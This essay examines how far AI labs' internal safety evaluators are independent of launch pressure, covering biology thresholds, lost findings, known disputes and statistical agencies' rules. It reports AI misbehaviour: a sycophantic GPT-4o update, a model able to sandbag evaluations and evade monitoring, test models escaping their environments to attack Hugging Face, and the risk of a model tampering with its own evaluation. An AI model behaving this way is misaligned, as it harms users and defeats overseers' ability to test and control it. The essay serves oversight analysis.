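# Structural independence for AI labs' internal safety evaluators

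## How does a lab's own safety testing reach a release decision?

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ evaluators to test new models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before release. A finding that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, can delay or stop a launch or limit what the product may do. The company that wants the launch also pays the evaluators, picks their managers and decides how much of their work the public sees. Structural independence means protecting the evaluators' work with rules on reporting, funding, access, publication and removal, so that it does not depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the company. Statistical agencies, auditors and safety inspectors faced the same problem before AI labs did.

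A lab's own staff do most of the safety testing, though outside assessors, whom the lab does not employ, also examine models. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, that it ran most of its evaluations in-house. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The underlying safety framework is the lab's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires safeguards or a halt.

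### One biology test, from task to score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators can't test for such harm directly, so they look for safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones.

Anthropic bases its biology tests for Mythos 5.1 on the threat that a model could significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote one of the tests for it, the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of multiple-choice questions that include images. Human experts averaged 22.1% on it, and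 Anthropic treats any model that matches that score as notable.

The evaluators then choose which version of the model to test. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly whatever its ability, so Anthropic took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. The evaluators next try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods as rewording prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round safeguards, and giving the model tools such as internet access. The evaluators run the test repeatedly and average the scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. On two longer tasks, in which a model must plan every step of acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87 against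 a threshold of 0.80.

Evaluators must judge what a score means for release before it becomes a finding, and this is harder than calculating the score. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the expert average, yet Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and out of caution treated Mythos 5.1 as passing. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. For this threshold, Anthropic also drew on experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2.

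### From the score to the system card

Under OpenAI's written procedure, its evaluators run automated tests before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. The evaluators put the results, and any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or laboratory studies.

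If the model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers how harm could occur, the safeguard against each kind of harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The advisory group judges whether this is enough and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI then publishes an account of the tests and its reasoning. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, for example, OpenAI reported that the advisory group had reviewed the results and placed both models below the "High" threshold in all three categories the framework tracks.

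A lab's internal safety tests can quickly affect how it handles and releases a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack ability, the top level of its framework, in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating when the model came out 27 days later. Before the launch, OpenAI had said it would at first open Astra's advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers. This case shows that an unwelcome finding can influence a release, but not how often such findings are ignored, because a finding that is dropped inside a lab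 leaves no public trace.

### Fourteen days before a launch

In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to launch a model in 14 days. The model scores 52% on a biology test with a threshold of 50%, and the evaluators ask for another week.

Suppose the model answered 104 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 52%. The standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 45% to 59%. Narrowing the margin to two points either way would take about 2,400 questions, so the evaluators will instead spend the extra week improving elicitation, reading the model's answers closely, and working with outside virologists for a few days. Everyone at the lab can guess that this work is more likely to raise the score than to lower it. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, although correcting a grading error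 could still lower the score.

The requested week is short by the field's standards. The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks for tests that include manual elicitation and some expert probing, and several weeks for the most thorough tests. But the week would take half the remaining time, leaving the other half for the safeguards report, the committee, the executive and the system card.

Delaying a release hurts a lab because a model is the newest for only a short time. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5, which equalled or beat Fable 5.1 on many evaluations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1's direct successor, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Releasing Fable 5.1 a week later would have shortened its time before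 Fable 5.2 by a tenth and its time before Opus 5.5 by a third.

A positive finding continues to cost money after the launch. Anthropic set an earlier model's safeguards conservatively in order to release it "both safely and quickly", according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The safeguards would sometimes catch customers' harmless requests and pass them to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

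The evaluators' own fortunes are tied to the lab's. The lab pays their salaries and usually grants them shares, which lose value if a rival gets ahead. The manager who reviews their performance may have a target launch date to meet. Few employers have frontier models to test, so an evaluator who leaves on bad terms has few places to find similar work. The people a biological attack would kill have no say in the evaluators' pay. Labs do have reasons to want honest tests, since a disaster would ruin them too, and many evaluators took the job because they worry about such disasters. But the pressure to launch can outweigh these reasons, because a disaster is uncertain and far off while the launch may be two weeks away.

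### Eight points at which a finding can be lost

A safety finding can fail to influence a release even if nobody falsifies a number. It can be missed or lost depending on which tests the lab chooses, how much time it allows for them, which version of the model it tests, how well it elicits the model's capabilities, how it interprets the results, what it reports to decision-makers, how they weigh the finding, and what the lab publishes.

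A lab first decides whether a model needs testing, since an untested model yields no findings to inform its release. OpenAI applies its framework to incremental updates only where capability has risen unexpectedly. Anthropic may skip uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it, for models that do not advance the frontier. Both rules are sensible because evaluators' time is scarce, but under both, someone has to guess a test's result to decide whether to run it. Pressure can influence that guess. A product manager may sincerely describe the new model as a small update, and an evaluator with three other launches that month may be relieved to agree.

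Time pressure weakens testing more directly. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, the testing period shrinks, and the tests that remain are the quick automated ones, which the AI Security Institute says have low accuracy. In 2025 The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may well be right, but outsiders can't check. In the 52% case, management could offer three days instead of refusing the week outright.

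Which version of the model gets tested matters because labs keep training until shortly before release. Anthropic's human testers generally worked with an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which the company considered representative. It may have been, but engineers have to build a helpful-only copy of the final model specially, and if they are busy with the launch, a lab may call an earlier snapshot representative because that copy isn't ready.

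How evaluators elicit a model's abilities can change its score more than most people expect. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, scored GPT-6 Astra at 63% with one set of connecting software and 99% with another. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, warns in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that even small changes in wording can shift results. A newer problem is that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, which OpenAI found when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Under pressure, evaluators stop early and accept the first setup that runs without errors, because the engineers who could build a better one work on the product.

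After a test produces a score, people have to agree on what it means. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's view that its November model stays below the CB-2 threshold, but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He disputed the company's judgment that the model had not crossed another threshold, a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress. The testing organisation METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a more cautious approach, in which the company treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Under that rule, if the threshold is 50%, a score of 52% counts as a crossing. So does 48% on a 200-question test, because the margin of error extends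 above 50%. Without such a rule, people will raise many reasonable doubts about the test when the score is 52% but won't question it when the score is 48%.

Findings get shorter as they pass from evaluators to executives. Suppose the evaluators report that a model scored 52%, with an interval of 45% to 59%. They add that elicitation is incomplete and that they cannot rule out that the model crossed the threshold, and they ask for another week. The committee's summary shortens this to "52%, close to threshold", and the executive's slide to "no clear crossing". Each version is accurate, but the slide omits the request for another week.

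An executive who receives a complete and alarming report can still go ahead with a release. A decision by management to proceed against the recommendation of evaluators or a safety committee is called an override. OpenAI openly allows overrides. Its leadership may reject the advisory group's advice or decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The company also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". An override can be justified, since an executive may know of a safeguard or a rival's release that the evaluators do not. But an executive who has promised customers and investors a launch will easily find such reasons to proceed, even when acting in good faith.

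Publication is the last stage. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses, to protect safety or intellectual property. The Frontier Model Forum adds a scientific reason for withholding material, which is that published test questions can leak into the training data of later models. A lawyer who removes a paragraph on those grounds may be right to do so. Haste also causes errors. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because a test had been misconfigured. Anthropic states on one page of the Mythos 5.1 card that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot, and two pages later that it took several biology scores from an earlier one. This looks like an editing mistake, but someone who read only the first page would be misled about which snapshot those scores came from.

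If a finding had a 90% chance of surviving each of the eight points independently, it would survive all of them only 43% of the time. In practice the losses are strongly correlated because the same deadline puts pressure on every point, so they will cluster in the launches where the finding matters most.

### Running tests and auditing them

A second test by an outside assessor would catch some of these losses and miss others. If the assessor repeated the biology test and got 55%, the lab would know more about the model. But the result wouldn't show whether the evaluators had asked for a week, who turned them down, how many runs the lab made before it reported one, or whether the executive ever saw the interval. An audit could cover these questions, because it examines whether the lab ran its tests properly and used the results as its own policy requires. Access to the model is enough to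 repeat a test, but an auditor needs run logs, drafts, minutes and the right to interview staff.

The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent testing to certify a system as safe. An audit is easier in one respect, because an auditor can establish that a lab tested the version it released without judging whether the test was any good. For the same reason, a lab could pass an audit by following a useless procedure exactly.

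Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can have outsiders test capabilities, stress-test safeguards and give expert opinions when it sees the need. The framework also calls for regular outside audits of OpenAI's security controls, but it names no outside auditor for the evaluation process. The Safety Advisory Group and the head of the safety organisation oversee compliance with the framework, and employees can report suspected breaches through an internal channel.

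### Five properties of independence

Structural independence has five separate properties, and a team can have some of them but not others, so the word "independent" is too vague for comparing arrangements.

| Property | A team has it if | How the team can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | it answers to someone who does not own the launch date | the product division sets its budget |
| Money | the launch's sponsors cannot cut its staff, pay or computing time | it tests only the version that engineers hand over |
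| Access | it can get the models, tools and records it needs without asking a favour | it sees everything and may publish nothing |
| Publication | it can release its findings without management's consent | it sees only the public product |
| Removal | nobody with a stake in the launch can dismiss, reassign or dissolve it | its reports go to a manager who files them |

As described in OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group has good access and a fixed place in the reporting line, but it lacks independent funding and protection against removal. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair, funds the work, and makes the decisions on which the group advises. Members serve for one year, so a chief executive can replace an overly cautious member without dismissing them, by appointing someone else when the term ends.

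The British government pays the AI Security Institute's staff, and no lab can remove them or cut the institute's budget. But the institute tests unreleased models by arrangement with the companies, and when OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, The Decoder noted that safety evaluations in Britain and the United States were still voluntary. A lab that disliked the institute's findings could therefore decline to send its next model.

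## What has happened when testing stood in the way of a launch?

No AI lab publishes a list of the launches its evaluators tried to delay. The known disputes became public through leaks, resignations and the labs' own accounts, and most involve OpenAI. The people involved have argued over how long testing should take and how much weight to give a concern, but they have not accused a lab of faking a score.

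### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big launch under its Preparedness Framework. The company invited staff to a launch party before its evaluators began testing the model in the spring of 2024. In a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. The evaluators completed the tests in one week, although employees complained.

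An anonymous representative of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had expected this, and in April he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time with the results. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

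The short schedule affected both the testing and the committee that had to weigh the results. OpenAI may not have missed any finding because of it, since the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass. The fallback was sensible because evaluators could have reported a bad result and OpenAI could still have launched on the planned day, with a weaker version that had already been tested. But a fallback helps only if the tests find a problem, and a week is too short for the slower tests.

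### From months to days

Nine months after Held promised more time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the work, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) notes that the company had once allowed months. It had allowed six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

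OpenAI defended the shorter schedule by pointing to automation. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. Automation partly justifies a shorter schedule, because a team with good software can do in days what once took weeks, but it doesn't speed up the work of outside experts who need time to probe a model by hand.

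Anthropic's schedule has tightened too. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that outside testers had only days with the model, released in February 2026, and that Anthropic now left only a month or two between releases. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test the model's biological abilities.

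The same system card has a small example of how the time allowed for a test can change a score. Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task with the model's help. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, against 0.61 for an earlier group using Opus 4.5. Anthropic cited the lower result in its summary to help explain why the new model fell below the next biological threshold. It mentioned only in the detailed section, more than 160 pages later, that the Opus 4.6 group had three days for the task and the Opus 4.5 group had four, which might explain some of the difference. The conclusion probably still holds, because the protocols contained 6.6 critical errors on average and Anthropic would have worried only if the average were below 1.8. Anthropic didn't say why the trial was shorter, and the reason may have had nothing to do with the launch.

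Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could use such access to tamper with its own evaluation. The company thought this unlikely for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### The update that felt wrong

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and is the most detailed public account of a lab discounting its own testers.

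The fault began in training. OpenAI refines a model by having it write answers, scoring them against several "reward signals" and adjusting the model towards answers that score well. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, one of OpenAI's model designers, also blamed a system message, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation.

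OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch. Automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

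OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease, because users in the trial had liked it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI missed the problem at two of the eight points. It had not chosen a test for sycophancy, and it gave too little weight to the testers who noticed something anyway. The testers were the only check that did not depend on whether users felt pleased. The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had partly trained the update to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by thumbs-ups, which favored a flattering model both times.

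Still, the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects points out that strange models are common in development, that diagnosing them is very hard, and that a lab has hundreds of other signals to consider before a release. A company that stopped for every vague complaint would seldom ship anything. But managers could have held the update for a few days while the testers tried to design a test for what they had sensed, since an update to a chatbot's personality was hardly urgent.

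Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to block on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy tests and planned a trial phase for volunteers. The new blocking rule is an improvement, because a tester's unease previously counted only as advice. But OpenAI did not say which testers could invoke the rule, how many would have to object, or who would settle a disagreement, so the same managers could hear the same complaint next time and make the same decision.

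### Safety documents that came after the product

OpenAI published its explanation of the sycophancy update within a week of withdrawing it. Labs have sometimes taken much longer to publish safety documents for new models. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a similar document, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August.

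These are failures at the publication stage. The labs may have finished testing on time and been slow to write up the results. But customers were using the models before anyone outside could read those results, and outsiders could not tell whether the evaluators had finished or had objected. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is the most troubling, because it meant the company could decide whether to publish a system card based on its own view of a model's importance.

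### Sixteen employees and a research threshold

Anthropic did publish a system card for Opus 4.6 at launch, and it described a doubtful judgement in unusual detail. The company had to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold it calls AI R&D-4, which a model reaches once it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. A model that crossed it would need a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

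Automated tests could not settle the question because Opus 4.6 had passed most of them. On one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, against a threshold of 300. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model could, within three months and with better tools, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already.

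Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. When explaining its release decision, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. The original split appears only in the detailed section near the end of the card.

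Even the revised count is weak evidence. If the 16 were a random sample of staff, five of 16 would give a 95% interval from about 14% to 56% for the share who thought the model could soon do the job. With none of 16, the interval would still reach 19%. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could only lower the count. It would not have caught a misreading by any of the other 11.

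Anthropic later let METR examine the survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raised the same objection to the follow-up, and more serious ones. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who saw a 40% chance and one who saw almost none would have given the same answer. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which METR thought might nudge people towards a low answer. METR also learned that one of the five dissenters had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%.

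METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but called the company's evidence for this inadequate. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model taking over a field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use on launch day. Anthropic kept the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not use it.

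In this case Anthropic weakened a finding, first by reinterpreting it and then by shortening it. The practical harm was probably small. Because it was so hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic chose to write the sabotage risk report that a model over the threshold would have required, although it published the report after the launch. Mowshowitz thought that releasing the model was correct but that the process was "breaking down", which seems right. A survey this small can back up a judgement that other tests support, but Anthropic used it as the main evidence because the other tests had stopped working.

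### Warnings at OpenAI in 2026

In the same month, OpenAI faced a dispute over what a finding required it to do. It had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, "High" for cyberattack ability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), safety experts said that the rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had failed to put them in place. OpenAI denied that its framework required them in this case. Nobody disputed the rating itself, so the evaluators' result had reached the decision-makers and the public intact.

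In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees told the newspaper that the company added no security measures in response. OpenAI said that it takes safety concerns seriously and acts promptly on reported problems.

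OpenAI had another chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to AI agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical account.

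The eight points concern what a test reveals about a later release, so this case does not fit neatly among them. The two employees objected to the way OpenAI was testing, and the harm came before any launch. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since a monitor raised the alarm in June and the people who could have stopped the test let it run. Evaluators therefore need the authority to halt a dangerous test as well as delay a release, and someone willing to use that authority needs to be on duty.

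David Robinson made a broader complaint when he left OpenAI that autumn. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes it needs. His view carries weight because few people have seen as many launches from the inside, but he does not identify a particular finding that managers ignored. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

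In late September, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns that researchers had raised, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated comparison of coverage by 15 news outlets. Along with the pause on internal Astra work in August, this is the best public evidence that a safety objection can stop work on a model at OpenAI. But both decisions came after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company was under intense scrutiny, so they are a poor guide to what happens before an ordinary launch that gets less attention.

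### Disputes that outsiders never hear about

Evaluators may get what they ask for more often than press coverage suggests. An evaluator who asked for another week and got it doesn't have an angry employee's reason to call a reporter. If a lab moves a launch date before announcing it, outsiders never learn of the delay.

Managers can also suppress a finding quietly. An evaluator who expects a refusal may never ask for more time, and one who is refused may drop the matter to protect their job. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and that they say it was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, colleagues with doubts about a launch may now hesitate to mention them.

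Even insiders may not know whether their lab followed its own rules. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", which made it impossible to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Responsibility may now be harder to trace. OpenAI has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, though the company disputes that description.

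The labs' own accounts are selective as well. OpenAI explained the sycophancy update after users had already seen the problem. Anthropic was freer to leave out its employees' original answers, and if it had printed only "none of 16", there would have been little to criticise. Ranking labs by their number of known incidents would therefore make the more candid ones look worse. OpenAI may feature prominently in these cases because its practices are worse, but it could also be because reporters watch it more closely and more of its former employees are willing to talk.

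Known cases reveal little about how often labs overrule their evaluators, because refusals and concessions may become public at different rates. Suppose the public hears about one in ten disputes in which a lab refuses its evaluators' request, and one in fifty in which it agrees. Five known refusals and two known concessions would then represent 50 refusals and 100 concessions. With the rates reversed, the same seven cases would represent 250 refusals and 20 concessions. Nobody knows the real rates. To find out how often it overrules its evaluators, a lab would have to record every request for more time or testing, its answer and the reason, and let someone outside the company read the log.

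## How do statistical agencies stop unwelcome figures from being held back?

Government statisticians measure unemployment, inflation and public debt, and their results can embarrass the ministers who approve their budget. AI evaluators are in much the same position, since their employer needs outsiders to trust their results but would sometimes prefer different ones. Statistical agencies have developed rules for this conflict over decades, and politicians in the United States and Greece have recently tested those rules severely.

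A minister can usually find easier ways to handle a bad figure than falsifying it, such as publishing it late, releasing a flattering interpretation first, switching to a method that gives a better result or replacing the statistician. The American rules grew out of a dispute over interpretation. In 1971 Harold Goldstein, an official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the US unemployment rate, gave reporters a less optimistic interpretation of a fall in unemployment than the labor secretary had. The Nixon administration ended the bureau's press briefings and later moved Goldstein to other work. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 4*, Congress responded to the administration's handling of the data by holding monthly hearings on unemployment. The budget office, which is part of the White House, issued Directive 3, a set of rules for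 releasing the most important economic figures.

### Release dates fixed a year ahead

Directive 3 now covers 36 statistics, including the monthly jobs report, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. The responsible agency must publish each one on a date announced in advance. The US chief statistician posts each calendar year's dates by 30 September of the year before, according to the official page *U.S. Federal Statistical System-Wide Products*. The date of a jobs report due in early December is therefore normally announced at least 14 months ahead, when nobody can know whether the news will be good.

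Fixed release dates also make it easier to tell when a figure is being held back. Suppose officials hold back 2% of figures, and 1% of the rest are late for innocent reasons. When a figure misses its date, the chance that officials are holding it back is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 67%. If half of the rest were late for innocent reasons, the chance would be only about 4%, and a minister could pass off a withheld figure as an ordinary delay.

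A release calendar can't ensure that an agency publishes its figures if the agency has no money, even when nobody objects to them. Because of the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its September jobs report seven weeks late. It never published an unemployment rate for October, because its staff had not surveyed households that month.

### Methods that the minister does not choose

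An agency could publish on time and still mislead people by changing how it counts. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* therefore requires agencies to choose their methods based on "strictly professional considerations". It also calls for agencies to explain their sources and methods, and allows them to correct people who misuse their figures. The principles are not legally binding, but they give statisticians a standard to cite when a minister asks for something improper.

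The jobs report shows how a published method works. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a large sample of employers how many people they have on their payrolls. It revises each monthly estimate twice to include late replies, and once a year it checks the series against tax records that cover nearly all employers. It makes these revisions whether they raise or lower the figures, so its staff never have to decide when to admit that an earlier figure was too high.

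### Who sees the figures early

Someone who sees a figure before the public does can prepare a defence, trade on it or press for changes. Under Directive 3, the president may receive the figures early through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and in practice White House economists get the jobs report the afternoon before. In June 2018 President Trump had already been told the numbers when he tweeted, about an hour before the release, that he was looking forward to seeing them. Traders correctly took this as a hint of good news. The tweet disclosed no number, but after it, his silence before any later release would also have been a hint.

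British rules are a compromise with ministers, who keep the legal power over early access to their own departments' figures but leave the daily decisions to a professional. The Code of Practice for Statistics sets standards for official figures, but the law bars it from covering pre-release access, which the government regulates by a separate order. That order generally limits early access to 24 hours, and government guidance describes access as "a privilege and not a right". The minister in charge of a department formally decides who gets it, but the department's chief statistician, known as the Head of Profession, carries out the order.

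In British departments, ministers and officials may also see figures early only after they have "attained their final form", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT release practice policy for official statistics*. This requirement matters more than the number of hours of early access, because it lets ministers prepare a response without letting them question the method while the figures can still change.

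The Office for National Statistics, which produces Britain's main economic figures, decided that even 24 hours was too long and stopped giving ministers routine early access in 2017. The current edition of the Code, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (October 2025), makes equal access one of its general principles. The order still allows departments to give early access, so the government's practice doesn't quite match that principle.

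### Half an hour without politicians

Even when a figure is published on time, the public may hear a politician's explanation along with it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985), the version of Directive 3 that introduced most of the current rules, barred executive-branch employees from commenting publicly for an hour after a release. Only agency staff explaining the technical details were exempt. This gave reporters time to read the agency's account before they heard the administration's.

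In 2019 the Office of Management and Budget asked whether officials should still have to wait an hour before commenting on new figures. The Council of Professional Associations on Federal Statistics argued in its *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* that faster media made the rule more important, because officials could now bypass the press and speak directly to the public. The office's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) cut the wait to 30 minutes, citing advances in communication technology, and changed nothing else. Half an hour is probably long enough for the first headlines to be based on the agency's text, but not for much independent analysis.

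Directive 4 applies similar rules to other government statistics. The agency writes the press release and describes the data neutrally. Officials who want to argue about policy do so in a separate statement, so they can respond as forcefully as they like without editing the statisticians' text.

### Control over content and timing

These rules work only if statisticians make the final decisions about what to publish and when. In the United States, Directive 1 set out four basic duties for statistical agencies: publish relevant and timely information, be credible and accurate, be objective, and protect the confidentiality of those who supply data. Congress later wrote these duties into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation*.

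The Trust Regulation (Office of Management and Budget, 2024), which took effect on 10 December 2024, spells out what the duties require. It binds other federal agencies as well as the statistical ones, requiring them to "enable, support, and facilitate" the statistical agencies' work. This improves on a rule that requires statisticians to be independent but doesn't require their superiors to let them. The regulation also rests on an act of Congress, whereas the budget office wrote Directives 3 and 4 as executive policy and can rewrite them. But the regulation does not stop the president from dismissing the head of a statistical agency.

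### A dismissal on the day of the jobs report

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, fewer than economists expected. It also cut its estimate of jobs added in May from 144,000 to 19,000 and in June from 147,000 to 14,000, a total reduction of 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

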